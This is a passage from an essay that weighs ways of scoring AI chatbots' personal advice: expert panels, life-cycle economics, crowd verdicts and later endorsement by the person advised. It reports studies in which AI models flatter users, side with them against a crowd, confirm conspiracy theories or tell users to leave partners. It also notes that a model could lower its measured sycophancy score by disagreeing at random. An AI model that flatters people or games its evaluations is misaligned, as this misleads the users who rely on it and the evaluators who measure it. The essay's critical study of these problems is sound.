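The imitator gets a perfect score, just as the machine that repeated a man's beliefs about himself did under the self-report key. Checking inter-rater agreement wouldn't reveal the problem, because the counsellors agree in every case, so the formula would estimate their accuracy at 100%.

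Developers often use the same experts' views to train a model and to test it. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to how its models should behave in sensitive conversations, and used them both to teach the models and to track their performance. Clinicians wrote ideal replies and rated the models' replies. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, OpenAI's automated evaluation found that 92% of the updated GPT-5's replies complied with the relevant guide, up from 27% for the previous version. This is good evidence that the model learned the guide, but it can't show that the guide is correct.

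In this case the guide may well be correct where it matters most. One of OpenAI's examples involves a user who believes passing aircraft are stealing his thoughts, and a chatbot that agreed with him would surely harm him. Clinicians also see what happens to some of their patients, so they have a chance to notice when their advice fails, unlike a career counsellor who never hears from a client again.

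### A standard from economic theory

Researchers can avoid a profession's habits by deriving the right answers from a theory. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, did this for saving and investing. Their standard is a life-cycle model, which economists use to work out how someone should spread spending over a lifetime when income, investment returns and the date of death are all uncertain. The person in the model chooses how much to spend and how to invest the rest so as to maximise the expected value of

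Σ βᵗ · cₜ^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

Here cₜ is spending in year t. The discount factor β is the weight on next year's satisfaction relative to this year's, so someone with a β of 0.95 is slightly impatient. The higher γ is, the less an extra dollar is worth to someone who already spends a lot, and the more the person dislikes risk.

Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write the messages they would send to a chatbot for financial advice, and 952 of the responses were usable. They then simulated people's lives from age 22 to 89. Each year went as follows:

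1. The computer picked a message by a real respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and changed the figures in it to match the simulated person's.
2. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 replied with advice.
3. Another language model turned the advice into amounts to spend, save and invest.
4. The simulated person followed the advice exactly, and the computer drew that year's investment returns and any change in job or pay.

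In one example, a 22-year-old who earned $29,480 asked how to start investing "in a smart and somewhat safe way". The advice amounted to spending $22,847 and saving $6,633.

The advice would move most respondents closer to what the theory recommends. A third of respondents owned no shares, but nearly everyone who followed GPT-5.2 would own some, mostly through diversified funds. They would also hold a smaller proportion in shares after 45. More than a fifth of respondents at every age had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, while virtually all the simulated people had more than that by 30. Choukhmane and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's more recent GPT-5.6 Terra.

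GPT-5.2 did worse on the details. When simulated people lost their jobs, it had them cut their spending by about half even if they had ample savings, whereas under the theory they would have drawn on those savings and barely cut back. It also tended to give round numbers, and about 30% of its recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%. Some of this was due to the questions, since the spending advice improved when the researchers wrote a detailed prompt themselves.

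Comparing advice with a theory is more informative than asking a panel to approve it, because the comparison shows exactly where the advice departs from the theory and by how much. It doesn't always show whether the departure is a mistake. To find out how patient a person would have to be to save as much as GPT-5.2 recommends, Choukhmane and colleagues looked for the values of β and γ that best reproduced its advice. In the March 2026 version of the paper, β was 1.044. A person with that β would care more about next year's spending than this year's, which is very unusual. GPT-5.2 may simply recommend too much saving. But the researchers also suggest that the advice might compensate for people's weak self-control, by setting a higher target to allow for people saving less than they are told to. The theory assumes perfect self-control, so it can't settle which interpretation is right.

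It is similarly hard to score advice that differs between people. GPT-5.2 recommended more shares to men than to women, and about a third of the gap remained when the messages were identical except for a label such as "I am a man". This looks like prejudice, but some difference might be justified because women live longer on average and face different risks to their income. Choukhmane explains in Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that there is no accepted framework for how advice should vary with such characteristics.

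Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to comparing an AI with the people it advises. But it compares the AI's advice with what people do, not with what they think would be good for them. Someone with $2,000 in the bank may know she should have more but be unable to save because her son needs a dentist. The simulated people can't borrow or buy a house, and they always follow the advice, so they can build up savings more easily than she can.

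The formula also counts only spending. The bookkeeper would earn a third more in the city, and a life-cycle model would precisely value what she could buy with that pay, but it would value Sunday lunch with her father only at the price of the food.

### Scoring advice for one known fault

A less ambitious approach is to check advice for a recognised fault instead of trying to identify the best advice. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, does this with sycophancy. Anthropic took a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In 37,657 of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. About a quarter of those requests concerned careers, so the bookkeeper's question is a common one.

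Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the conversations. It checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. By this standard, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations overall, in 25% of those about relationships and in 38% of those about spirituality. Claude gave in more often when people objected, and they objected most often in conversations about relationships.

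The advantage of this approach is that the grader can recognise some bad advice without knowing the right answer. If a woman describes a quarrel and Claude declares that her husband is "definitely gaslighting" her, Claude has gone beyond its evidence, because it has heard only her side. The grader can mark this as a fault even if the husband turns out to be as bad as she says.

For the same reason, a low rate of sycophancy is weak evidence that the advice is right. The AI that told the bookkeeper to go would probably pass, because it disagreed with her. An AI that gave her good reasons to stay and admitted what it didn't know would pass too. An AI could even lower its rate by disagreeing with people at random. Some researchers therefore measure sycophancy against human verdicts on the same dilemmas, which at least penalises disagreement for its own sake.

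Anthropic also uses one Claude model to grade others. Its staff checked a small number of the results by hand, but if Claude models share a blind spot about flattery, the grader will miss the cases the adviser got wrong. The counsellors' shared error is the same problem, but across a profession rather than one developer's models.

Anthropic used what it learned to create training examples about relationships, and Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic on that topic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic doesn't credit the training with the whole drop, because much else changed between the two models. It also doesn't claim to have measured good advice. It says other things matter too, including honesty and respect for people's autonomy, and leaves open what good guidance from an AI is and how to measure it.

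### Does an AI that matches experts beat the person?

People sometimes use such results to argue for the superiority claim. They reason that the AI matches the experts and the experts know better than the person, so the AI knows better than the person. This sounds like saying that Ann is as tall as Bob and Bob is taller than Carol, so Ann is taller than Carol.

An AI that usually agrees with an expert can still be right less often than a person who is less accurate than the expert. Suppose an expert is right in 85 of 100 yes-or-no cases and an AI gives the same answer as the expert in 85. If the expert is wrong in all 15 cases where they differ, the AI is right in all 100. If the expert is right in all 15, the AI is right in only 70, and a person who is right in 75 is better than the AI but worse than the expert. To rule this out, researchers would need to know who is right in the cases where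 the AI and the expert disagree, which requires evidence besides the expert's opinion.

For some questions, there is plenty of such evidence. If the bookkeeper's father takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and wants to add ibuprofen for his knee, a pharmacist will warn him that the combination can cause serious bleeding. He can't learn this from his feelings or his long experience with his knee. Researchers can count how many patients bleed, so the pharmacist's authority doesn't depend on other pharmacists agreeing with her. An AI that reliably gives the same warning knows more about the danger than he does.

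Compound interest is similar. Someone who keeps $1,000 in savings at 4% while owing $1,000 on a credit card at 20% will, after five years, have about $1,217 in savings and owe about $2,488 if she pays nothing off. An AI that tells her to pay off the card is right, even if she mistakenly thinks the two roughly cancel out. The bookkeeper could do this sum herself, so even here the argument depends on who is asking.

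In both cases, the person and the expert disagree about a fact, and the person already cares about the result. The father doesn't want to bleed, and the woman with the credit card doesn't want to owe more money. If the father said he would accept some risk to walk without pain, the pharmacist could tell him how large the risk was, but she wouldn't know from her training how much a walk is worth to him.

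The bookkeeper's attachment to her town is mostly of this last kind. Career counsellors know more than she does about salaries and which jobs lead to promotion, but not about how much it matters to her to live near her father. An AI that matched their judgments perfectly would have no advantage over her on that point. Their agreement could even be misleading. If people become career counsellors partly because they think careers are important, that shared view may be the main reason a panel of them agrees that she should go.

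The bookkeeper isn't an authority on everything about her attachment either. Vazire and Mehl recorded students and found that, on average, the students judged their own behaviour no better than their friends and families did, and the bookkeeper has never lived away from home. A counsellor who has helped forty clients move might predict better than she can how lonely she will be in her first winter. If she goes, somebody can check that prediction. Whether the job is worth a lonely winter to her is a separate question, which the counsellor can't settle from experience with other clients.

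## Studies that score advice by agreement with a crowd

A thousand strangers cost less than a panel of career counsellors and don't share one profession's habits. Researchers either ask such a crowd whether the bookkeeper should take the job and mark the AI's answer against the majority's, or show the crowd the AI's reply next to a human adviser's and ask which is better.

As with a self-report key, an AI can't beat the crowd when the crowd's verdict is the answer key. A panel that compares replies sets a looser limit, since people often recognise a good answer they couldn't have written. But the AI can win only on qualities the panel notices.

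### Verdicts from a forum

On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict or dilemma and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other members reply and vote on the replies. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree. In the top reply, a member explained that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

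In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a forum that had judged each poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. In the 2025 preprint of the same title, they explain that they took the top comment as the forum's verdict and had the models answer only with the forum's abbreviation for guilty or not guilty.

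The human rate of siding with these posters was 0% because the researchers had picked only posts with guilty verdicts. A model that answered at random would have sided with about half of the posters, so the 51% doesn't by itself show a bias towards the user. A model that found every poster guilty would have had a perfect score. To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers would also need posts whose authors the forum had cleared. A model that favoured the user would judge those correctly, while one that answered at random would get about half of them wrong.

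A second set of 3,027 requests for advice gives better evidence of bias, because the human answers were mixed. Reddit users and professional columnists endorsed what the person had done or planned in 39% of cases. Cheng and colleagues report that the models' rate was 48% higher on this set and 49% higher overall. These figures appear to be percentage points, because the charts in the paper show differences from the human rate. That would mean the models endorsed the person's actions in about 87% of cases on this set. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported the overall difference as "49 percent more likely than a human", which would suggest a rise from 39% to only about 58%.

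These rates count only replies that took an explicit stand, which for the median model were 885 of 3,027. Cheng and colleagues also counted the other replies and report that the models still endorsed actions far more often than humans did. The tests ran between March and August 2025 on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the exact rates describe an earlier generation of models.

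*ELEPHANT* (2025), a related benchmark, also compares models with crowdsourced answers. The models validated the user in 72% of cases, compared with 22% for the crowd. They left the user's framing of the problem unchallenged in 88% of cases, but the crowd did the same in 60%. This is a weakness in the crowd as a standard, because a stranger who reads only one side of a quarrel has little basis for challenging that side's framing.

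The biologist Shaoshuai Meng objected to the paper in a letter to *Science*, arguing that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people behave in real life, where they also flatter each other. Cheng and colleagues replied, in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, that no single human baseline is perfect because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. They had chosen judges with no stake in the conflict, and they leave open whether friends would have sided with the user more or less often. Simanaitis (2026) quotes the exchange in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*. If a user wants an outside opinion, strangers seem the right comparison. The bookkeeper's friends would be kinder to her than Reddit users, but they would also know more about her.

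The forum's members also decide who is in the wrong, which is a moral question and different from the bookkeeper's. The person who left the rubbish behind was in the wrong, but might not have been any better off for carrying it home. A model can agree with the forum in every case and still be a poor judge of what would make someone's life go well.

### What flattery did to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants, on how sycophantic replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined having written a post that the forum had condemned. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum, then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, make things better or change something about themselves. In the third, 800 people talked with an AI for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past.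 The researchers had instructed the AI to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

*Difference between participants who got sycophantic replies and those who got critical ones, in points on a scale from 1 to 7, from Cheng and colleagues.*

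When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. Yet the sycophantic replies, which went against the crowd's verdict, won more approval in the moment: participants rated them 9–15% higher in quality and were more inclined to return to that adviser.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy distorts people's judgment. The forum's verdict gives them some basis for this in the imagined conflicts. In the live chats, however, nobody had established who was in the wrong, and the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants had presumably behaved well. If the critical AI persuaded one of them to apologise for something she had been right to do, the researchers would record that she was more willing to repair the relationship,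 even though her judgment had become worse.

Everyone got an AI that took a side, so the design also can't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. The researchers had considered a neutral reply but found that people often read it as approval. The experiments show that an AI's stance can change what people intend to do after one short conversation, but not whether anyone apologised or whether the relationship or the person was better off a month later.

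### Which advice a panel prefers

In a study published in 2025, Danica Dillion and her colleagues had GPT-4o answer dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and asked a crowd to rate its advice and his. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. The raters judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Nuance was the only quality on which the two did not differ significantly.

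In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says it is wrongheaded to assume that crowd workers who casually evaluate a situation are more reliable than Appiah. He suggests that someone who reads quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah thought about at length. This is a fair objection to the claim that GPT-4o gives better moral advice, but it doesn't show that Appiah's advice was better, since people can think for a long time and still be wrong.

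Style may explain part of the result. Dillion and her colleagues found that GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, though they thought this only partly explained its ratings. In an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues had 299 American adults rate moral judgments by GPT-4 and by humans without knowing which were which. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributed GPT-4's apparent advantage to its style. The human judgments in that study came from undergraduates, who had less practice than Appiah in writing moral advice.

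In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) controlled for style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. They also used 20 dilemmas published after the model's release, because GPT-4o might have seen some of the columns in Dillion's study during training. Raters found Appiah's and the AI's advice about equally useful. When they had to choose, they picked the AI's advice 57% of the time.

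Laypeople showed the clearest preference, choosing the AI 59.6% of the time. Academics and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time and business students 51.3%, and neither figure differed significantly from an even split. There were only 11 experts in this part of the study, far too few to show that people with more training are harder to impress.

In a second experiment, Meincke and colleagues showed that a panel's choice also depends on what it knows about the source. When participants saw only the dilemmas, 72.6% preferred to hear from a human expert. When they saw both pieces of advice, 53.2% preferred the human's with correct labels and 46.3% preferred it without labels. The advice was the same with and without labels, so the labels seem to have raised preference for the human's advice by about seven percentage points.

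Cheng and colleagues found that participants thought better of a reply when they believed a human had written it, but the reply changed their view of the conflict about as much when they believed an AI had written it. A panel's preference is therefore a poor guide to how strongly advice will affect the person who receives it.

Like the ratings of Reddit advice in Kumar and colleagues' study, these comparisons are limited because they don't test the AI against the person who asked. An AI can win all of them and still know less than the letter-writer about the letter-writer's own good.

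### Consensus scoring and the exceptional judge

Psychologists who test emotional intelligence have long scored people against a crowd. A question might describe a grieving man and ask which remark would comfort him most. No one has an independent answer key, so the best-known test, the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, uses a method called consensus scoring. A large sample of people answers the questions first, and each answer a later test-taker gives earns the proportion of the sample that chose it. If 60% of the sample chose one remark and 5% chose another, the first earns 0.60 and the second 0.05.

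The highest possible score therefore goes to whoever gives the most common answer to every question. Suppose a hospice nurse knows that the remark most people think is comforting tends to make the bereaved feel worse. She chooses an unpopular one instead and scores 0.05, the same as someone who picked it by accident. Critics objected early on that such a test can't identify anyone wiser than the majority. They also objected that it can't include very difficult questions, because most people would get them wrong and consensus scoring would count their answer as correct.

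The test also has a key based on the answers of emotion researchers, and the two keys gave similar scores. This agreement is reassuring if the researchers knew better than the public, but the keys would also agree if both groups made the same mistakes.

A better defence is that the majority partly decides what is true on some questions. A word means what its speakers take it to mean, and a gesture can be rude because people find it rude. If someone asks an AI whether her late reply will offend a colleague, the reactions of a thousand people are good evidence. The bookkeeper's question is different, because time with her father would not become less valuable to her if most people came to think that careers matter more than family.

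### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known reason to trust a majority is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each judge has the same probability p of being right, independently of the others. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single judge, and the probability that it is right approaches certainty as the group grows. If p is below one half, the majority does worse than a single judge and is almost certain to be wrong when the group is large.

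Three judges are enough to see how this works. If each is right 60% of the time, all three are right in 0.6³ = 21.6% of cases. Exactly two are right in 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%. The majority is right in both situations, so its accuracy is 64.8%. For 101 judges, a majority needs at least 51 votes, and the same reasoning gives

P(majority right) = Σ C(101, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)^(101−k), summed from k = 51 to 101

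Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 101 judges are right.

| Number of judges | Majority right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each judge is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 65% | 43% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |

Whether judges are right 60% or 45% of the time determines whether a researcher should trust the crowd or do the opposite of what it recommends. The researcher can't tell from the votes alone, because a split of about 60 to 40 could come from judges who are right 60% of the time and mostly chose the right answer, or from judges who are right 40% of the time and mostly chose the wrong one. Telling these cases apart requires an answer key, and researchers used the crowd because they didn't have one.

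People could easily be right less than half the time on questions about a good life. If most strangers overestimate how much a higher salary would add to the bookkeeper's happiness, a large majority will tell her to go for that reason, and asking more strangers will only make the result look more certain.

The strangers' independence matters as much as their accuracy. Suppose each stranger has a 70% chance of being right on 80 of 100 questions, and a popular misconception lowers that chance to 20% on the other 20. On average, each stranger is right 60% of the time, as in the table. But a majority of 101 gets nearly all of the 80 right and nearly all of the 20 wrong, so its accuracy is about 80%, and a million strangers would do no better. Reddit members can also read each other's comments before they vote, so a post with 5,000 votes may contain far fewer independent opinions.

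### When the minority knows something

Some methods try to find the people in a crowd who know more than the rest. Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but most people think it is Philadelphia, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city there. Giving more weight to confident voters doesn't help, since those who are wrong are about as confident as those who are right.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, then ask them to predict what share of the others will say yes. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who say no expect to be in the minority, because they know Harrisburg is the capital and can see why others would guess Philadelphia. If people predict on average that 75% will say yes, and only 60% do, then "no" gets 40% of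 the votes instead of the predicted 25%. Prelec and colleagues call "no" the "surprisingly popular" answer and choose it, even though most people voted yes.

The method depends on an argument about two possible worlds. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% say yes in the actual world, where it isn't. People know roughly how others would vote in each world but not which world they live in, so their predictions of the "yes" vote fall between 60% and 90%. Only 60% say yes, so "yes" gets fewer votes than predicted and "no" gets more. Prelec and colleagues prove that for ideally rational respondents, the method always picks the answer best supported by the available evidence.

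The method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, and 48% fewer on the capitals alone. The art prices are a real example of Condorcet's theorem working against a crowd. The average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority vote of the professionals got this right only 10% of the time.

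All 490 questions had known answers, which made it possible to count the errors. Prelec and colleagues argue that the method can also handle claims no one can verify, such as what would have happened under a different policy, and can be used to judge artistic merit. If so, it might seem ideal for questions about a person's good.

The method could work for part of the bookkeeper's question. Suppose researchers ask a crowd whether she would be lonelier in the city than she expects. This has a true answer even if she stays and nobody ever learns it. People who have made such a move may know something that others don't, and may also know that others will get the answer wrong. The method depends on that pattern.

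Whether she should accept the loneliness for the sake of the job is harder to judge. Suppose 65% of strangers say she should go, but on average they predicted that 80% would. "Stay" is then surprisingly popular. The minority may understand something about family that the majority has missed. Or people may care more about family than they assume others do, perhaps because ambition gets talked about more. In that case, we would learn that people misjudged public opinion, but nothing about what is good for her.

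The proof can't help us choose between these explanations, because it assumes that there is a right answer and that people's votes depend on it. An objective-list theorist could accept that there is a right answer about the value of family life, but she would still have to show that people's votes depend on it, as their votes about Pennsylvania depend on where the capital is. If no fact settles how the two lives compare, there aren't two possible worlds for the votes to distinguish, and "surprisingly popular" means only that a view has more supporters than people expected.

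### What strangers don't know about her

A crowd has an advantage over a single adviser because people's biases largely cancel out in a large group if they differ from person to person. A recently divorced man, for example, may see every marital quarrel as a reason to leave, while a woman whose own marriage survived a bad decade may see every quarrel as something to work through. Kolar and his colleagues found that the pooled ratings of just two acquaintances matched students' recorded behaviour better than the students' own ratings did.

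But those were acquaintances, while the thousand strangers know only what the bookkeeper typed, and averaging their answers can't supply what she left out. If an AI knew from her old messages about the summer she spent missing her closest friend, it might advise her to stay when the crowd told her to go. Researchers who used the crowd as the answer key would then mark the AI's advice wrong, even though it was based on better knowledge of her.

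Strangers from the same country also share assumptions about how people should live. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their human answers probably reflect prevailing American norms. Suppose most people in one country would tell the bookkeeper to take the job, and most in another would tell her to stay near her father. Her score for good judgment would then depend on where the researchers recruited the crowd, even though her life was the same.

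Norms can matter to her good. If everyone in her town would blame her for leaving, she may lose friends, and people from that town can predict this better than anyone else. But they might be bad judges of whether she should care how her neighbours react.

Researchers could instead ask the strangers about their own lives. A crowd of a thousand probably includes many who once left their home town for work, and they could report how the first year went. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes a speed-dating study that suggests why this might help. Before each date, students read either a profile of the person they were about to meet or another student's account of the experience. Those who read the account predicted their own experience more accurately, although students had expected the profile to be more useful. The bookkeeper might likewise learn more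 about her first winter in the city from twenty people who have been through one than from a thousand votes on whether she should go.

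## Asking the person afterwards

Suppose the bookkeeper follows the AI's advice and moves to the city. Three years later, a researcher asks her whether she is glad she went. By then she knows things that neither the career counsellors nor the thousand strangers could have told her, such as how her father took the news and how she spends her Sundays. If she says she is glad, it seems pedantic to insist that the advice was bad.

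Later endorsement appeals to people on both sides of the argument about the superiority claim. Those who think an AI might know a person's good better than she does need a standard that allows the AI to be right when she is wrong. Under this one, if the bookkeeper, who leaned towards staying, later endorses the move, the AI was right and she was wrong. Those who dislike paternalism can accept the standard too, because no panel or majority overrules her. Ideal-adviser theorists also have reason to like it.

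### Better off by her own lights

Economists and lawyers had argued about this standard for years before anyone applied it to chatbots. In their book *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommended that governments and employers steer people's choices, without removing any options, to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'* (2017) explains what the phrase requires in different kinds of cases.

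Many of Sunstein's cases are easy. Edna, a professor, thinks she should join her university's retirement plan but never gets around to it, and she is glad when the university starts enrolling everyone automatically. Ted wants to stop smoking, and does so after the government puts gruesome pictures on cigarette packets. Both would have approved of the nudge beforehand and approve of it afterwards, so a researcher would get the same answer at either time. Sunstein compares such help to a GPS device, which gives the driver a better route than she would find herself but lets her choose the destination.

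It is unclear how many people are like Ted. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, and 70% said they did. In his reply, *'Better off, as judged by themselves'* (2017), the economist Robert Sugden pointed out that the question began by telling people that many others believe they have such an issue, which is itself a nudge. He would rather count how many people use devices that restrain them. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers were using a "panic button" to lock about 3,000 accounts a week.

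Other cases are harder. Mary's default health plan is a cheap one with limited cover. She likes it and has no interest in switching. If her default had been an expensive plan with generous cover, she would have liked that one just as much. Thomas is seriously ill and unsure whether to have an operation. His doctor recommends it and stresses what he could lose without it, so he agrees. If the doctor had advised against it and stressed what he could lose by having it, he would have followed that advice too.

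Sunstein accepts that his standard can't be used to choose between these worlds. It rules out any plan that Mary would dislike, but she would be content with either of these two. He thinks one has to decide between them by examining her welfare directly or by looking at what informed people choose for themselves. An AI in the doctor's place would have a similar problem, because Thomas would give it full marks whether it recommended the operation or advised against it.

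Sugden thinks the problem goes further, because Thomas may not have a settled opinion even after he has agreed. Shortly before the operation, he might look at a medical website that emphasises the risks and wish he had chosen differently. His judgment depends on how the options look to him at the time, so we can't use it to decide how they ought to look to him. Thaler and his co-author could appeal to what Thomas would prefer if he were fully informed and made no errors. Sugden replies that psychology gives no reason to believe people have such hidden, stable preferences.

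The bookkeeper's answer could also depend on when a researcher telephones. In the week of her promotion, she may say the move was the best thing she ever did, but after missing her father's birthday she may say the opposite. Averaging the two answers treats her moods as noise around a true verdict, and Sugden doubts that there is one. His objection is weaker when a person gives the same answer in every mood and after hearing both sides. A study can check whether answers are this stable, and for some people and some choices they will be.

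Sunstein himself doesn't treat such verdicts as final. He writes that the goal is welfare and that people's own judgments are a good, if imperfect, way to test for it. So the bookkeeper's answer is evidence about her good, and we need to know how strong that evidence is.

### Thumbs up, then regret

A chatbot company can easily collect momentary approval. Users of Claude, for example, can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *Who's in Charge?*, a large study by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), two of whom worked at Anthropic, compares such ratings with signs of later regret. The researchers looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that the AI could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. In one typical pattern, Claude declared a user's partner "toxic" and said the user must leave.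 In another, it wrote out complete romantic messages and told the user when to send them.

A Claude model graded 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for at least one of these three problems.

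The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that a user had actually acted against their own values or made a value judgment that wasn't theirs. According to Anthropic, users liked such conversations in the moment but tended to rate them poorly when the users appeared to have acted on them.

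The grader had only the text of a single conversation, so it had to infer what people did from what they typed. Nobody followed users from one conversation to the next, so the finding doesn't compare the same people before and after. Someone might report that she had sent the message Claude wrote, then add "I regretted it instantly" or "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the signs of action often included expressions of regret and that this explains the low ratings. So the finding is largely that people who tell Claude they regret following its advice also click thumbs-down.

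Suppose a thousand people send a message that Claude wrote. Nine hundred are pleased and a hundred regret it, but only 20 of the hundred return to the conversation to complain. The grader picks out those 20, and their terrible ratings are very weak evidence of how the thousand felt. The study would also miss the 80 who regretted the message but never said so, which is one reason Sharma and colleagues think they undercounted. They found signs of regretted or otherwise misaligned action in only 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations.

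The exception was a group of users who came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and who appeared to act on them by ending relationships or preparing public announcements. Some lost money or friends. Most still believed the theories, and conversations of this kind had above-average ratings. This is a problem for anyone who wants to replace momentary approval with later endorsement, because these people still approved after they had acted. The false belief that led them to act also shaped their opinion of the advice.

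### Patients who changed their minds

Psychiatrists have asked people for a later verdict in much harder circumstances. Doctors sometimes hospitalize patients against their will because they believe the illness is making them refuse treatment. In *Mental Health and Law* (1975), the psychiatrist Alan Stone justified this with what he called the "thank-you theory": a patient who resists now will be grateful once the treatment has worked. The theory resembles the superiority claim, with a doctor in place of the AI, and researchers can check its prediction.

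In *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (1999), William Gardner and colleagues interviewed 433 psychiatric patients, some of whom had entered hospital voluntarily, within two days of admission. They interviewed 267 of them again four to eight weeks after discharge. Of the patients who had first said they didn't need to be in hospital, 52% now said they had needed it. Only 5% of those who had first thought they needed it changed their minds. If patients had simply been wavering, we would expect the two figures to be closer.

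But looking back, patients still felt as coerced as they had at the time, and those who had felt coerced did not seem thankful, even if they now thought they had needed to be there. The doctors therefore score fairly well if patients are asked "did you need it?" but badly if they are asked "are you grateful?". The wording matters just as much for AI. Researchers in a British trial asked people whether an AI's advice had made them feel better, and the bookkeeper could truthfully answer no and still say she would take the job again.

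A larger English study shows how much the results depend on who answers. In *Patients' Views and Readmissions 1 Year After Involuntary Hospitalisation* (2009), Stefan Priebe and colleagues began with 1,570 patients admitted to hospital against their will. They interviewed half in the first week and 51% of that half again a year later. Of those interviewed again, 40% thought their admission had been justified.

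That 40% covers only about a quarter of the patients. Out of every 100 people admitted, roughly 10 said a year later that the doctors had been right, 15 did not, and 75 gave no answer. The true share who agreed with their admission could be anywhere from 10%, if all of the missing patients disagreed, to 85%, if they all agreed. It is hard to guess which way the missing answers would move the figure, since one former patient may refuse an interview because she is still furious, while another may have recovered, moved house and stopped opening letters from the hospital.

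Patients who were more satisfied with their treatment in the first week were more likely to say a year later that the admission had been justified. However, these patients may just be people who are satisfied with most things.

The same kind of dropout could distort a study of AI advice, since people who got bad advice may delete the app and ignore the survey. The patients who came to agree with their doctors had also all been to hospital, so even a perfect response rate could not show what they would have thought if the doctors had sent them home.

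### Glad either way

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman, in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009), considers a choice much like the bookkeeper's. One job pays a lot but takes eighty hours a week. The other pays enough to live on and leaves far more time for your family. You realise that if you took the second job, you would be glad you had, and this seems an excellent reason to take it. By "glad", Harman means that you would prefer what happened to what would have happened otherwise, whether or not you felt cheerful about it.

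Harman then applies the same reasoning to a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. If the girl has a child now, she will love him and be glad that she had him, but it doesn't follow that she should have him. Harman thinks the young mother can see quite clearly that her life would have gone better if she had waited and still, with perfect reason, prefer the world that has her son in it. She therefore rejects the explanation that love will cloud the girl's judgment. Instead, she argues that the girl doesn't have that reason before she conceives, because there is no son yet for her to love.

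The argument from gladness seems to rely on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you won't be in a worse position to judge by then, you should have that preference now. A similar principle about beliefs is plausible. If you know that tomorrow's evidence will make you 90% sure that a bridge is unsafe, you should stay off it today. Beliefs should match the facts, and whether the bridge is safe doesn't depend on who you become overnight. But preferences can reasonably depend on whom you love and what kind of person you are, and a choice can change both.

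Suppose the bookkeeper meets someone in the city and has a daughter. She is glad she moved, since otherwise her daughter wouldn't exist. A researcher who scores the AI by later endorsement would record a success, even though the AI recommended the job for its salary. If she had stayed, she might have been just as glad to have spent her father's last years with him, and the same researcher would have recorded a failure.

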